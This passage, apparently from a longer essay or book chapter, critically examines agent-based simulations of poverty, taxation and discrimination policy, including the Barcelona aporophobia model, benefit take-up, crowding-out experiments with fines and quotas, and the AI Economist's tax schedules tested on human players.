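Most of the simulated societies described so far have invented inhabitants. *Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?* (Aguilera, Montes and colleagues, 2024) bases its inhabitants on data from Barcelona and places them under real Spanish laws. Montes and Sierra, who had built the tax model, were both on the team.

Aguilera and colleagues studied whether laws that discriminate against poor people make a society more unequal. The philosopher Adela Cortina coined the word aporophobia for such discrimination. The simulated citizens have no prejudices, so discrimination exists only in the laws. The researchers labelled three laws as discriminatory and three as not, with help from charities that work with homeless people.

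### Agents driven by their needs

The 100 agents represent four of Barcelona's ten districts: Eixample, Gràcia, Les Corts and Sarrià-Sant Gervasi. City data give the distribution of age, gender, rent and income in each district, and charities supply figures on homeless people and migrants whom the city's records miss. The program draws each agent's attributes from these distributions. The simulated city is much less realistic. It is a grid of 10 by 10 squares with workplaces, schools and hospitals placed at random.

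The behavioural rule comes from a simulation of the COVID-19 pandemic and follows the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. Each agent has needs such as food, shelter, financial security and friendship. A need's satisfaction level lies between 0 and 1 and decays over time, and its urgency is 1 minus that level. The agent gives every available action a score:

score(a) = Σ importance(c) × Σ satisfaction(n, a) × urgency(n)

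The inner sum runs over the needs n in a category c, such as physiological needs, and the outer sum runs over the categories. The term satisfaction(n, a) is how fully the agent expects action a to meet need n. The agent takes the action with the highest score.

Suppose a homeless agent's urgency is 0.8 for food and 0.4 for shelter, two needs in the same category. A reception centre satisfies food by 0.5 and shelter by 0.8, so it scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.72. Stealing food satisfies food completely and shelter not at all, so it scores 0.80 and the agent steals. If the modeller had entered 0.7 for food at the reception centre, the centre would have scored 0.88 and the agent would have gone there.

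These numbers are invented, but the ones Aguilera and colleagues used also determine how many agents break the law. The researchers tuned those values by hand in trial runs until the agents' wealth, actions and needs looked typical for their status. They report no comparison with records of what people in Barcelona do.

### Six laws in code

| Norm | Whom it affects in the program | Effect |
|---|---|---|
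| 1. Unemployment benefit | Unemployed agents, every month | Adds €700 |
| 2. Minimum income | Agents with no wealth, every month | Adds €735 |
| 3. Housing | Homeless agents, every month | Provides a home and changes their status to unemployed |
| 4. Fine | Agents who sleep on the street or steal food | Takes €500 |
| 5. Prison for unpaid fines | The same offenders, if they have no money | Sends them to prison and adds €500 to their debt |
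| 6. Eviction | Bankrupt agents, every month | Takes away their home |

The charities considered the last three discriminatory. Each norm is either on or off, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Aguilera and colleagues ran each combination ten times for 2,880 steps of one simulated hour, or four months. Employed agents have to go to work, all agents have to sleep at night, and they choose their own actions only from 5 pm.

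At the end of each run, the program computes the Gini index (GI) of wealth. Aguilera and colleagues report most results as percentage changes from a society with none of the six norms. The lowest index, 0.405, is 18.8% below that baseline, so the baseline must be about 0.50. Applying the other percentage changes to this baseline gives the remaining indices, and the tax model's formula for equality, 1 − 2 × GI, converts them to alignment scores.

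| Norms in force | Change in the Gini index | Gini index | Equality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Minimum income, housing or fines, each alone | about +3.5% | 0.52 | −0.03 |
| Eviction alone | +4.7% | 0.52 | −0.04 |
| Prison for unpaid fines alone | +18.3% | 0.59 | −0.18 |
| All three benefits (1 to 3) | −18.8% | 0.405 | 0.19 |
| Everything except unemployment benefit | about +20% | 0.600 | −0.20 |

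Unemployment benefit is the only norm that lowers the index by itself. The last two rows are the extremes among the 64 combinations. The index generally rises with the share of discriminatory norms in force, which Aguilera and colleagues present as evidence that aporophobia is related to inequality. But this relationship is partly built into the simulation, because the discriminatory norms take money, freedom or homes away from poor agents, while the others provide money or homes.

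### Effects the size of the noise

The ten runs of a combination differ because the program draws new agents each time. Aguilera and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.018 for the combination with the lowest Gini index and 0.020 for the one with the highest. A 3.5% change in the index is about 0.017, so a single run could easily show the minimum income lowering inequality.

If the other combinations vary as much, the difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of about 0.0085. The rise under the minimum income is then about two standard errors, which is borderline evidence for a single comparison and weaker when several are made. All the norms are also compared with the same baseline. If its ten runs happened to come out slightly too equal, every norm would seem to increase inequality by a similar amount, and four of the six do. About 180 runs per combination would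 reduce the standard error to 0.002, enough to determine whether the rise is real. The effect of prison, about 0.09, is more than ten standard errors, too large to be explained by chance.

It would be odd if the minimum income really increased inequality, because it gives money to agents who have none, and none of the six norms takes that money from anyone else. The share of agents who finish in the lowest wealth bracket is 23.8% with no norms in force, 26.6% under the minimum income and only 7.9% under unemployment benefit, although the two monthly payments are almost the same. The timing of the payments may explain why the two norms differ. Agents receive unemployment benefit every month and can save some of it, but they receive the minimum income only once they have nothing left, so they may stay near the bottom of the wealth distribution.

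Housing has little effect on the index because the index measures only money. Homeless agents who get housing become eligible for unemployment benefit, but this doesn't seem to lift many out of poverty. With all three benefits in force, 7.0% of agents still finish in the lowest bracket, and nearly all of them are unemployed.

The prison norm has a large effect, with 37% of agents finishing in the lowest bracket, all of them homeless. But the norm as listed doesn't take away anyone's home, so some other part of the program must be changing their status. It would be worth finding out which part before drawing conclusions about the penal code.

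### What the code leaves out of the law

Unemployment benefit increases equality the most, and the program's version is more generous than the law. In Spain, claimants must have paid enough contributions, according to the paper's description of the norm. The program pays every unemployed agent, including homeless agents whom the housing norm has just reclassified as unemployed.

The main assumptions of the model in *An Agent-Based Model for Poverty and Discrimination Policy-Making* (Montes, Curto and colleagues, 2022) are that every policy works exactly as written and that every agent knows all the rules, including the benefits it could apply for. The aim was to study the effects of policies without also modeling the officials who carry them out.

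The 2024 paper adds that agents follow the rules perfectly. If this were literally true, the norms on fines and prison would never apply, so it presumably means that no agent escapes the consequences of breaking a rule. Agents also don't consider penalties before acting, because the formula for choosing an action has no term for them. A fine in this model can therefore make people poorer but can't deter them, although deterrence is the usual argument for fines.

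The sample is also small. With no norms in force, about seven of the 100 agents end up both homeless and in the lowest wealth bracket. Several of the norms target this group, and its size varies by two or three agents from one random draw to the next.

### Benefits that people don't claim

Official figures on Spain's minimum income can be used to check the assumption that everyone entitled to a benefit gets it. The fiscal watchdog AIReF estimates how many households meet the financial conditions and how many of those have applied. According to Diario de Ibiza's *Seis de cada diez hogares que podrían cobrar el Ingreso Mínimo Vital no lo piden* (2026), AIReF's latest evaluation found that 52% of eligible households had not applied by December 2025, rising to 64% in Catalonia, the region around Barcelona. In the areas studied, 455,401 of about 1.03 million eligible households (44%) were receiving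 the benefit.

An earlier AIReF study, covered by El Español's *El ingreso mínimo vital no llega al 78,7% de los hogares pobres* (2026), found that lack of information is the main reason people don't claim the benefit. Some people also fear having to pay the money back later. The assumption that everyone knows the rules therefore fails for the people this norm is meant to help.

Homeless people claim the minimum income even less often. Badenes Plá (2025), in *Determinants of IMV take-up among homeless people in Spain*, found that only 7% of those entitled receive it. The size of the payment did not encourage people to apply, and those in greater need applied less.

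With no norms in force, about 24 of the 100 agents in the simulated city finish in the lowest bracket, roughly 17 unemployed and seven homeless. The program pays all 24 if they all qualify. If the unemployed applied at the Catalan rate and the homeless received the benefit at the rate Badenes Plá found, only six or seven would get it, even if the authorities refused nobody. This is a rough estimate, because the official figures count households and the model counts individuals.

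If those who miss out are otherwise similar to those who don't, a norm's effect shrinks roughly in proportion to its coverage:

real score ≈ score with no norms + coverage × (model score − score with no norms)

If all three benefits had 44% coverage, their combined equality score would fall from 0.19 to less than 0.10. The true coverage of unemployment benefit and housing may be quite different. The model score for the minimum income alone is slightly below the baseline, so the formula implies that paying fewer people would make the society more equal. This absurd result is another reason to doubt that score.

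Evidence on poverty supports the idea that the effect shrinks in proportion. An evaluation described in El Cronista's *Sube el ingreso mínimo vital* found that the minimum income had reduced the poverty gap, the distance between poor households' incomes and the poverty line, by 30%. At full potential, it would have reduced the gap by 58%. The minimum income therefore achieved a little over half of its possible effect while 55% of eligible households were not applying.

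Incomplete take-up can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one norm pays €735 to those who apply and another pays €400 automatically to everyone entitled. The first is more generous with perfect take-up, but at the Catalan application rate it pays an average of at most €265 per entitled household, less than the automatic payment. The errors don't cancel because only one of the norms requires an application.

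Processing applications also takes time. El Español reports that the most common approval time was 150 days, which is longer than the simulation. Infobae's *Más de la mitad de los beneficiarios del Ingreso Mínimo Vital recibe otra ayuda social* (2026) puts the average processing time in 2025 at 99 days. At that speed, someone who applied on the first day would get an answer about three weeks before the simulation ended.

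AIReF found that receiving the benefit also lowers the probability of having a job by 12% (reported in Porcel, 2026, *Dos de cada tres hogares de Baleares renuncian al Ingreso Mínimo Vital*). The simulated agents cannot respond this way because the simulation sends everyone with a job to work.

### How to build a synthetic population

Aguilera and colleagues planned to replace their 100 agents with a validated synthetic population, a set of simulated people whose attributes match census or survey data. Aguilera, Albertí and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Enriched Population Synthesis*, describe three families of methods for building one:

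- Synthetic reconstruction starts from known totals and allocates individuals or households to an area until the numbers fit.
- Combinatorial optimisation draws real records from a sample and looks for the selection that best matches the area's totals.
- Statistical learning estimates how likely each combination of attributes is and draws new people from that distribution.

Totals for each attribute don't show how the attributes combine. If 20% of residents are over 65 and 20% live alone, these may be largely the same people or hardly overlap. Individual records show the overlap, but they are often old or cover few people. Aguilera and colleagues combine totals and individual records in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which attributes depend on which, with a table of probabilities for each dependence. The program might draw a person's age first, then education given age, then employment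 given both.

Their Barcelona version gives each agent more than 70 attributes. The data come from city statistics covering 1.6 million people, a sample of 120,000 records from the 2011 census, and much smaller surveys, with between 1,300 and 3,100 respondents, on friendships, political opinions and values. Attributes that all the sources share, such as age and gender, link them. If one survey covers friendships and another covers trust in the government, the network can connect the answers only through the shared attributes, so it would miss any tendency for isolated people to trust the government less than others of the same age, gender and education.

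Aguilera and colleagues propose validating such a population by comparing it with the original data. One of their measures is the Wasserstein distance, which is the minimum total of probability moved, multiplied by the distance it moves, needed to turn one distribution into the other. A small distance shows that the population has the right mix of people, but not that they behave realistically. For example, two simulated Barcelonas could have identical distributions of age, income and values even if everyone claims the minimum income in one and 36% apply in the other.

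Adding values gives the modeller more information, but survey answers don't specify how an agent behaves. The modeller, or a language model that plays the agent, still has to decide how much low trust reduces the chance of applying for a benefit.

### TaxAI and ten thousand households

Mi, Xia and colleagues (2024) model more of the economy in *TaxAI*. Their simulator has households, a government, a bank and a firm that represents all of industry. They calibrated it with real data, ran it with up to 10,000 households, and call it the most realistic simulator for optimal tax policy. By their comparison, the AI Economist handled at most ten households and was not calibrated with real data.

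If the differences between runs of the Barcelona model come from independent draws of households, simulating 10,000 households instead of 100 would reduce the standard deviation from about 0.019 to 0.002. A single pair of runs would then be enough to detect a change of 0.017, but adding households or runs would not reduce model error.

Like the households of Evans and colleagues, those in TaxAI learn how much to work and save. They face taxes on income, wealth and consumption, and some of them learn to avoid tax. Each tries to maximise its lifetime utility, the sum over time of

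βᵗ × (c^(1−θ) / (1 − θ) − h^(1+γ) / (1 + γ))

where c is consumption, h is hours worked and β reduces the weight of the future. The number θ determines how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, and γ how quickly extra work becomes unpleasant.

The choice of γ strongly affects how households react to a tax. With consumption held fixed, the best number of hours is proportional to the take-home pay for an extra hour, raised to the power 1/γ. If a tax cuts that pay by a fifth, the household works 20% less when γ is 1 but only about 11% less when γ is 2. As with the rival rules for tax evaders, data from a single year is not enough to determine which value is right. Whatever γ is, a household that maximises its utility would not leave a benefit unclaimed because it had never heard of it.

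### From testing norms to optimising them

The Barcelona project originally planned to optimise norms, not just switch laws on and off. *A norm optimisation approach to SDGs* (2022) proposed using Montes and Sierra's method, probably with a genetic algorithm, to find the levels of redistribution and equal opportunity that best reduce poverty and discrimination. Each agent's level of prejudice against the poor would have determined which norms it was willing to obey. The project's website, run by the research institute IIIA-CSIC, still lists this optimisation as the third stage. The project also plans to compare Barcelona with Johannesburg and New York.

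The 2024 model includes neither varying obedience nor a search over amounts. It was run 640 times, while one generation of the search in the tax model needs 50,000 runs. Aguilera herself writes in *Agent-based Modeling for Policy-Making in Inequity Contexts* (2025) that the model needs technical and conceptual refinements before it can inform the real world.

Her team's next model deals with people who don't come forward. *Agents Trusting Agents?* (Aguilera, Curto and colleagues, 2025) simulates homeless people's access to healthcare in Barcelona. To see a family doctor, a homeless person without an address must first register through the city's social services, and many don't trust social workers enough to register. In the simulation, agents with low trust take longer to register and to recover. Removing the registration requirement improves the agents' health and saves money, because fewer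 of them end up in hospital, where each costs €1,000.

Low trust is a more realistic obstacle than anything in the 2024 model, but there is still little evidence for how it works. Real data on homeless people's choices were scarce, so Aguilera and colleagues generated artificial data from a formula, using weights they chose for factors such as past trauma. They then estimated those weights from the artificial data. This tests the estimation method but adds no information about real people. The simulated city is also smaller than before, with 8 or 16 homeless agents and 15 social workers.

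AIReF recommends better information, personal help with applications and automatic checks of who qualifies. In the 2024 model, these reforms would have a relative alignment of exactly zero, because every simulated agent already receives everything it is entitled to. A search in this model could only propose changing the benefit amount, which did not encourage the homeless people in Badenes Plá's study to apply.

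## How real people respond to fines, audits and quotas

The simulated citizens of Barcelona claim every benefit they are entitled to, while many real ones never apply. Simulations can also misrepresent how people respond to fines. The evaders in the tax model ignore the fine, and more calculating agents weigh the gain from breaking a rule against the fine they expect to pay. Real people sometimes break a rule more often because it carries a fine, which neither kind of agent would do.

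### A fine for late parents

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, which closed at 4 p.m. When a parent came late, a teacher had to wait with the child. The researchers counted late arrivals for four weeks, and then six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. Twelve weeks later, those centres dropped the fine without explanation. The other four centres never had a fine.

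| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Suppose a designer values punctuality and scores it as 2c − 1, where c is the share of pick-ups that are on time. With one pick-up per child per day, the six centres' score fell from 0.90 to 0.81 when they introduced the fine. In a model where parents weigh the 10-shekel fine against a few extra minutes at work, the fine would have scored higher than no fine, so this was a rank reversal.

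Gneezy and Rustichini attribute the result to what parents learned from the fine. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents could fear that coming late too often would have serious consequences, such as the centre excluding their child. The fine suggested that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. Parents tested this over three or four weeks, and when the fine ended they still had no reason to expect anything worse.

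Another explanation is that the fine turned a favour from the teacher into a service that parents could buy. This would be a case of crowding out, where a fine, payment or control weakens people's own motives to cooperate. The two explanations call for different behavioural rules, because the fine only gives parents new information under the first but changes what they want under the second.

### Repeating the day-care experiment

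*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005), a follow-up with ten centres, recorded each family's lateness. Late arrivals rose again under the fine and rose further after it ended. The increase was larger in families that had often been late before. This seems to fit the first explanation better, since a loss of conscience should show most clearly in parents who used to be punctual.

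Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, found evidence for the second. They paid participants in advance to do a task. Anyone who broke the contract kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Average performance was the same with no fine, a low fine and a fine proportional to the extra work, because the fines made selfish participants more reliable and public-spirited ones less so. When the fine went to the experimenter instead of the partner, it no longer looked like payment for the extra work, and the public-spirited participants became more reliable. A modeller who saw only the averages would conclude that fines do nothing, which would be wrong for a population with a different mix of people.

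A fine for late parents can also work. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, studied the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013. Deschamps and Pénin point to three differences from Haifa:

- The town designed the fine with a working group that included parents.
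- It justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused the staff, and not by its cost.
- The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort.

The French case does not settle which explanation is right, because the threat of exclusion gave parents something worse than a fine to fear, while the appeal on behalf of the staff kept punctuality a matter of duty. The evidence is also weaker than the evidence from Haifa, because it compares one year with the next in a single town. Lateness was already rare there, at about 0.6% of pick-ups, compared with nearly 5% in Haifa before the fine.

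In online surveys about an imaginary day-care centre, people say they would be late less often if there were a fine. The actual behaviour of parents in Haifa is better evidence than these predictions, but the surveys are a reason not to assume the Haifa result holds everywhere.

### A rank reversal in numbers

An invented example shows how crowding out can mislead a designer who scores compliance as 2c − 1, where c is now the share of people who obey a rule.

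| | Compliance without a fine | Compliance with a fine | Score without | Score with | Relative alignment of the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| Real group | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The model's prediction is 0.4 too low for the group without a fine and 0.6 too high for the group with one, so the predicted difference between the groups is off by 1.0.

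The real group might consist of 70 conscientious people, who obey without a fine, and 30 calculating people, who don't. With a fine, 20 of the calculating people start obeying. But 30 of the conscientious people come to see the fine as a price and stop obeying, so compliance falls from 70 to 60.

If the two types always react in these proportions, the fine would still raise compliance in any group where fewer than about 61% of people are conscientious. In a group where 50% are conscientious, compliance would rise from 50% to about 62%. The designer therefore needs to know the share of each type and how each reacts to the fine, but records from a time without a fine can show only the shares.

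### Firewood quotas in Colombian villages

Quotas can also work less well than intended. In *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999) ran an experiment with 112 people from rural Colombia who depended on local forests. They played in groups of eight, and in each round every player chose how many months, from 0 to 8, to spend collecting firewood. Firewood earned points for the collector, but the more the group collected, the worse everyone's water became. The experimenters exchanged the points for money at the end.

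A group earned the most if each member collected for one month. Purely selfish players would each collect for six months and earn 24% as much. The villagers collected for a little over four months.

After 8 to 11 rounds without talking, the experimenters changed the rules. Nine groups could now talk for three minutes between rounds, but could not make threats or agree to share money afterwards. The other five still could not talk, and got a quota of one month per person. Each member had a 1 in 16 chance of an audit in every round and, if caught, lost 100 points for each month over the quota.

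The expected penalty was therefore 6.25 points per extra month. By the payoff formula, it would have to be about 43 points to make a selfish player obey when everyone else does. The weak quota should still have helped, because it lowers a selfish player's best choice from six months to five. Talking doesn't change the payoffs, so a model of selfish players would predict no benefit from it.

| Rule | Predicted points per round, selfish players | Villagers' points per round, last three rounds |
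|---|---|---|
| No quota and no talking | 155 | 403 |
| Quota | 268 | 366 |
| Talking | 155 | about 460 |

The figure of 403 comes from the groups that later got the quota. The model ranks the quota first, but it came last among the villagers. The rankings differ mainly because the model greatly underestimates how well the villagers did without any rule.

The result depends on how long the experiment runs, and a designer who stopped it after three rounds would have chosen the quota. In those rounds, villagers under the quota collected for an average of 2.6 months and earned 537 points, more than the talking groups' average of 471. As they learned how weak the enforcement was, they went back to collecting for about 4.1 months.

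Cardenas and colleagues conclude that the quota crowded out concern for the group. Before the quota, villagers collected for 3.5 months less than their most profitable choice. By the end, the gap was 1.7 months. But part of the gap closed because the quota lowered the most profitable choice. If the other seven members collect for 34 months in total, that choice is eight months without the quota and five with it. A villager who ignored the audits and collected for five months throughout would seem to become selfish, because the gap would fall from three months to zero.

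The fall in earnings does not depend on that yardstick, but it did not happen in every group. One of the five quota groups obeyed almost perfectly and earned 641 points a round, close to the maximum of about 645. Earnings in the other four fell from 373 points to 296, and penalties probably account for only about 25 of the points lost. With so few groups, one more obedient group could have changed the average considerably.

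### How often incentives weaken cooperation

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, reviewed fifty experiments with more than 26,000 participants from 36 countries. In their model, someone who receives a subsidy s for each unit they contribute to a public good gains the following from one more unit:

φ + s + λ₀ × (1 + λc + s × λm)

Here φ is the person's own material return from the public good, and λ₀ is the strength of other motives, such as altruism or duty, when there is no incentive. λc is the change in those motives caused by the mere presence of an incentive, and λm is the change caused by each additional unit of incentive. Economists usually set both to zero, so that the effects of money and duty add up. Negative values represent crowding out, and positive values represent crowding in, where the incentive strengthens the other motives. In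 an earlier version of the review, Bowles and Reyes presented crowding out as a form of the Lucas critique in which policy changes what people want.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimated both effects from an experiment with 192 German students. Without an incentive, selfish students would have contributed 25 units, but the real students contributed 37. The experimenters then offered the highest contributor a bonus large enough that selfish students would have contributed 50. Actual contributions rose to only 53, so the amount beyond self-interest fell from 12 units to 3.

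The bonus still raised contributions by 16 units, but a small bonus might not have raised them at all. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimate that the presence of a bonus removed 21% of the students' extra contribution, and that each unit of bonus then had 26% less effect than it would have had without crowding out. On their fitted line, any bonus below about 8 units reduces contributions. A designer who has to pay for incentives will be tempted to choose small ones, whose effects a model without crowding out is most likely to get wrong.

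Crowding in appeared in 31% of the experiments. In a later study by Cardenas, Colombian villagers extracted 44% less of a shared resource than selfish players would have. Under a small fine, they extracted 55% less than selfish players would under the same fine. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes say the fine drew attention to the recommended limit. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the villagers in the firewood experiment also had a stated limit.

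Who chooses the penalty can also affect how people respond. In another experiment in the review, Swiss students contributed no more when the experimenter imposed a mild penalty, but complied much better when they had voted for the penalty themselves. A simulation that represents only the size of the penalty would score both versions the same.

These experiments do not show how common crowding out is in ordinary life. Most use games about sharing or cooperation, where people have motives that an incentive could weaken. Behaviour in such games does predict some behaviour outside them, though. For example, Brazilian shrimpers who cooperated more in a game also cut larger holes in their traps, which let young shrimp escape and protected future catches.

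The effects do not always last, either. Parents in Haifa kept arriving late after the fine ended, but Moros, Vélez and colleagues (2022) found no such damage among Colombian farmers who received temporary payments for conservation. After the payments stopped, the farmers contributed at least as much as before.

A designer who finds evidence of crowding out may reasonably use larger incentives rather than smaller ones. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes compare this to a doctor who prescribes a stronger dose after finding that a treatment is weaker than expected. Gneezy and Rustichini likewise expect that a very large fine would have stopped parents from coming late.

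### Danish tax audits

People may pay their taxes because they are honest or because they have little chance to cheat. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) examined both possibilities with an experiment on more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people from both halves.

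In Denmark, tax evasion was close to zero for income that a third party, such as an employer, reports to the tax authority, but substantial for income that people report themselves. Overall evasion was modest because third parties report most income. Past audits and threatening letters made people declare more of the income they report themselves but had no effect on the rest.

In the tax model, a fixed 5% of people are evaders, but the Danish results suggest that evasion also depends on the kind of income. The same person may be honest about a salary and dishonest about cash from a second job.

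The tax model also uses a single detection probability. Suppose instead that the authority detects 95% of hidden wages and 5% of hidden cash income. These invented figures illustrate how much reporting matters. With the equality system's 61% fine on the evaded tax, hiding one euro of tax would cost an average of 0.95 × 1.61 = €1.53 for wages and €0.08 for cash. Requiring more businesses to report what they pay people could therefore reduce evasion more than a larger fine would, but the tax model does not include such a rule.

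The opportunity to evade also affects who evades. The model picks evaders at random. But if people who report their own income tend to be richer, fewer evaders would start in the poorest group, and the fairness score with no norms in force would be lower than −0.59.

In Danish data, higher tax rates increased the evasion of self-reported income, but the effect was small compared with legal tax avoidance. The model's assumption that evasion stays fixed may therefore be reasonable when comparing moderate taxes. It is much harder to justify for a system that takes 79% of a group's wealth at every step, because that rate is far outside the range of the Danish data.

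### When fisheries managers trusted their models

A faulty model can do serious damage when a government relies on it. *Using agent-based simulation to inform policy* (Edmonds and ní Aodha, 2019) describes the collapse of the cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador. During the 1980s, mathematical models indicated that the cod were recovering, and investment in the fishery continued. Inshore fishermen repeatedly disputed the figures. In 1989 the fisheries department revised its models and found it had overestimated the stock by up to a factor of two. In July 1992 the Canadian government banned cod fishing in the area, and 30,000 people lost their jobs in a day.

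An error of that size can make a cautious quota reckless. If managers let the fleet catch 20% of the estimated stock, and the real stock is half as large, they are letting it catch 40% of the fish. Researchers also blame overfishing, environmental conditions and poor management for the collapse, so the models were only part of the cause. The models were not agent-based, and their error was in the number of fish, not in how people respond to rules. The case is therefore better evidence of how governments use models than of how reliable alignment scores are.

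Edmonds and ní Aodha warn that people who work with a model for a long time can start to see the world through it and dismiss evidence that doesn't fit, as happened with the fishermen's objections. They consider agent-based models especially risky because these models look realistic and contain so many assumptions that it is hard to tell when someone is using one outside the conditions it was built for.

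In a talk at INET Oxford, an economics research institute, Ernesto Carrella drew a more optimistic conclusion from other fisheries. Governments have tried closed seasons, equipment limits and tradable quotas, but existing models failed to predict how fishers would adapt to defeat these rules. Carrella proposed agent-based models as the remedy because they can represent people who adapt.

A few lines of code could give simulated parents a sense of duty that a fine weakens, but the modeller would still have to decide by how much. A figure based on Haifa would probably have led Asnières-sur-Seine to reject a fine that worked. Edmonds and ní Aodha recommend using agent-based models to look for ways a policy could go wrong, without treating the results as predictions. A modeller doing this can simulate both kinds of parent without knowing which town the real parents will resemble.

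## Rules designed in simulation and then tried on people

A designer who can't predict how people will react to a rule can test it on some of them first. Several research teams have done this in small online games played for money. They first optimise a rule against simulated players, some of which maximise their own reward while others imitate recorded human play. They then let people play under the rule and compare the results with those of other rules.

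### Taxes designed for reward maximisers

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) built a simulated economy of four agents on a grid. The agents collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses. A house earns the least skilled agent 11.3 coins and the most skilled 22.2. Each agent uses reinforcement learning to maximise a utility that rises with its coins and falls with its work.

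A planner, also trained by reinforcement learning, sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. It can change the rates at the start of each of ten tax periods, and every agent gets an equal share of the revenue. The planner maximises productivity, the total number of coins, multiplied by equality, which is

1 − GI × n / (n − 1)

With four agents, the Gini index cannot exceed 0.75, so the factor n/(n − 1) makes the scale run from 0 to 1.

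The planner's main rival is a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez for the best tax rate at a given income:

τ = (1 − G) / (1 − G + α × e)

G is the weight society gives to extra money for people above that income. α is larger when many people earn about that much and few earn more. The elasticity e is the percentage rise in people's income when the share they keep after tax rises by 1%. For G = 0.2 and α = 2, an elasticity of 0.5 gives a tax rate of 44%, and an elasticity of 1 gives 29%.

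In simulation, the planner beat the Saez schedule by 16% on equality times productivity. Compared with no taxes, it raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%. In the journal version, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) report that the planner beat the Saez schedule by 12% on equality times productivity and by 8% on a welfare measure that gives poorer agents more weight.

The planner kept its lead even though the agents learned to lower their taxes by alternating between high and low incomes. Suppose the rate is 40% on the first 100 coins earned in a period and 20% on anything above that. An agent who earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 80 in tax, but one who earns 200 in one period and nothing in the next pays only 60. The agents could not hide income, however, so the simulation leaves out the kind of evasion that Montes and Sierra's tax model includes.

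Zheng and colleagues write that their framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because the agents adapt to each tax. This claim is too strong, because the agents' goals stay fixed, as they do for the households of Evans and colleagues. They also argue that rational agents are a reasonable assumption for taxation, where the stakes are high and people face the same choice repeatedly. But in Spain, many eligible households fail to apply for a minimum income payment worth hundreds of euros a month.

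### The camelback schedule with people

For the human trials, Zheng and colleagues recruited US participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Groups of four played five-minute episodes under four tax systems: no taxes, US federal tax rates, the Saez schedule and a schedule from the AI Economist. Participants earned about $11 on average for half an hour. The game differed from the simulation in several ways:

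- Nobody could trade, because the researchers found no trading interface that was usable enough.
- Only building counted as work, and each house cost 50% more labour than in the simulation.
- People produced less than the simulated agents, so the researchers divided the boundaries of the income brackets by three.
- The screen displayed how many more houses a player could profitably build.
- A fixed schedule, called "camelback" for its shape, replaced the planner that adapts taxes to the economy. The researchers chose it from a set of AI-designed schedules that had done at least as well as the older tax systems in simulation.

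| Measure | Episodes analysed | People | Result for the camelback schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality times productivity | 51 | 58 | Close to Saez and US federal rates, better than no taxes |
| Welfare weighted towards the poor | 60 | 51 | Better than all three alternatives |

People never played under the planner that had a 16% advantage over Saez in simulation, so we can't conclude that this advantage vanished with people. They played under the camelback schedule, which was only competitive with Saez in simulation and was competitive with people too. The simulated result therefore roughly matched the result with people, but this was a weak test. Results varied widely between episodes, and with about 13 episodes per tax system, two schedules could easily look equal when one was better.

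The Saez schedule may also have been a weaker baseline than it could have been. Its rates came from the simulation, so they reflect the elasticity of the simulated agents. A government would estimate the elasticity from data on people, which might lead to quite different rates. Because the experiment compared two schedules fitted to simulated agents, it doesn't show how the AI-designed schedule would perform against a Saez schedule fitted to the players.

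Two of the adjustments made the transfer easier. The researchers needed data on people's earnings to rescale the brackets, so they could not have set them from the simulation alone. The game also displayed the number of profitable houses, which helped people act like the reward maximisers the schedule was designed for.

The analysis also has two weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues dropped 14 of 125 episodes because the group had earned fewer than 1,000 coins. They wanted to exclude players who had connection problems or had not taken part properly, but productivity is also part of the outcome. If a tax discouraged people from working, this rule could remove its worst episodes. They also treated each participant as a separate observation when they analyzed equality times productivity, although four participants shared every episode. They compared whole groups for weighted welfare, so that result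 is more reliable.

Unlike the simulated agents, people also blocked others from reaching wood and stone, and sometimes trapped them in corners. Zheng and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of trade. In the simulation, a skilled builder profits when others collect materials, because it can buy those materials. Without trade, other players are only competitors. Leaving out trade therefore seems to have changed how people treated one another, and the planner had never designed taxes for an economy with blocking.

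The journal version lists five main results, none of them from the human trials. It also warns that conclusions from this simulated economy are not meant to be applied to the real world.

### Rules trained on cloned players

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained their simulated players on human data. In their game, four players receive coins in each of ten rounds and decide how many to invest in a common fund. One player gets 10 coins, and the other three each get the same amount, between 2 and 10. The fund grows by 60%, and a redistribution rule divides it among the players. If everyone gets an equal share, an investor gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin invested, so a selfish player invests nothing.

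The researchers compared three hand-made rules with one designed by AI. The hand-made rules can give very different payouts. Suppose the richer player has 10 coins and invests 5, while the others have 4 each and invest them all. The fund then grows from 17 coins to 27.2.

| Rule | How it divides the fund | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 6.8 | 6.8 |
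| Libertarian | By coins invested | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the fraction of their own coins that players invested | 3.9 | 7.8 |

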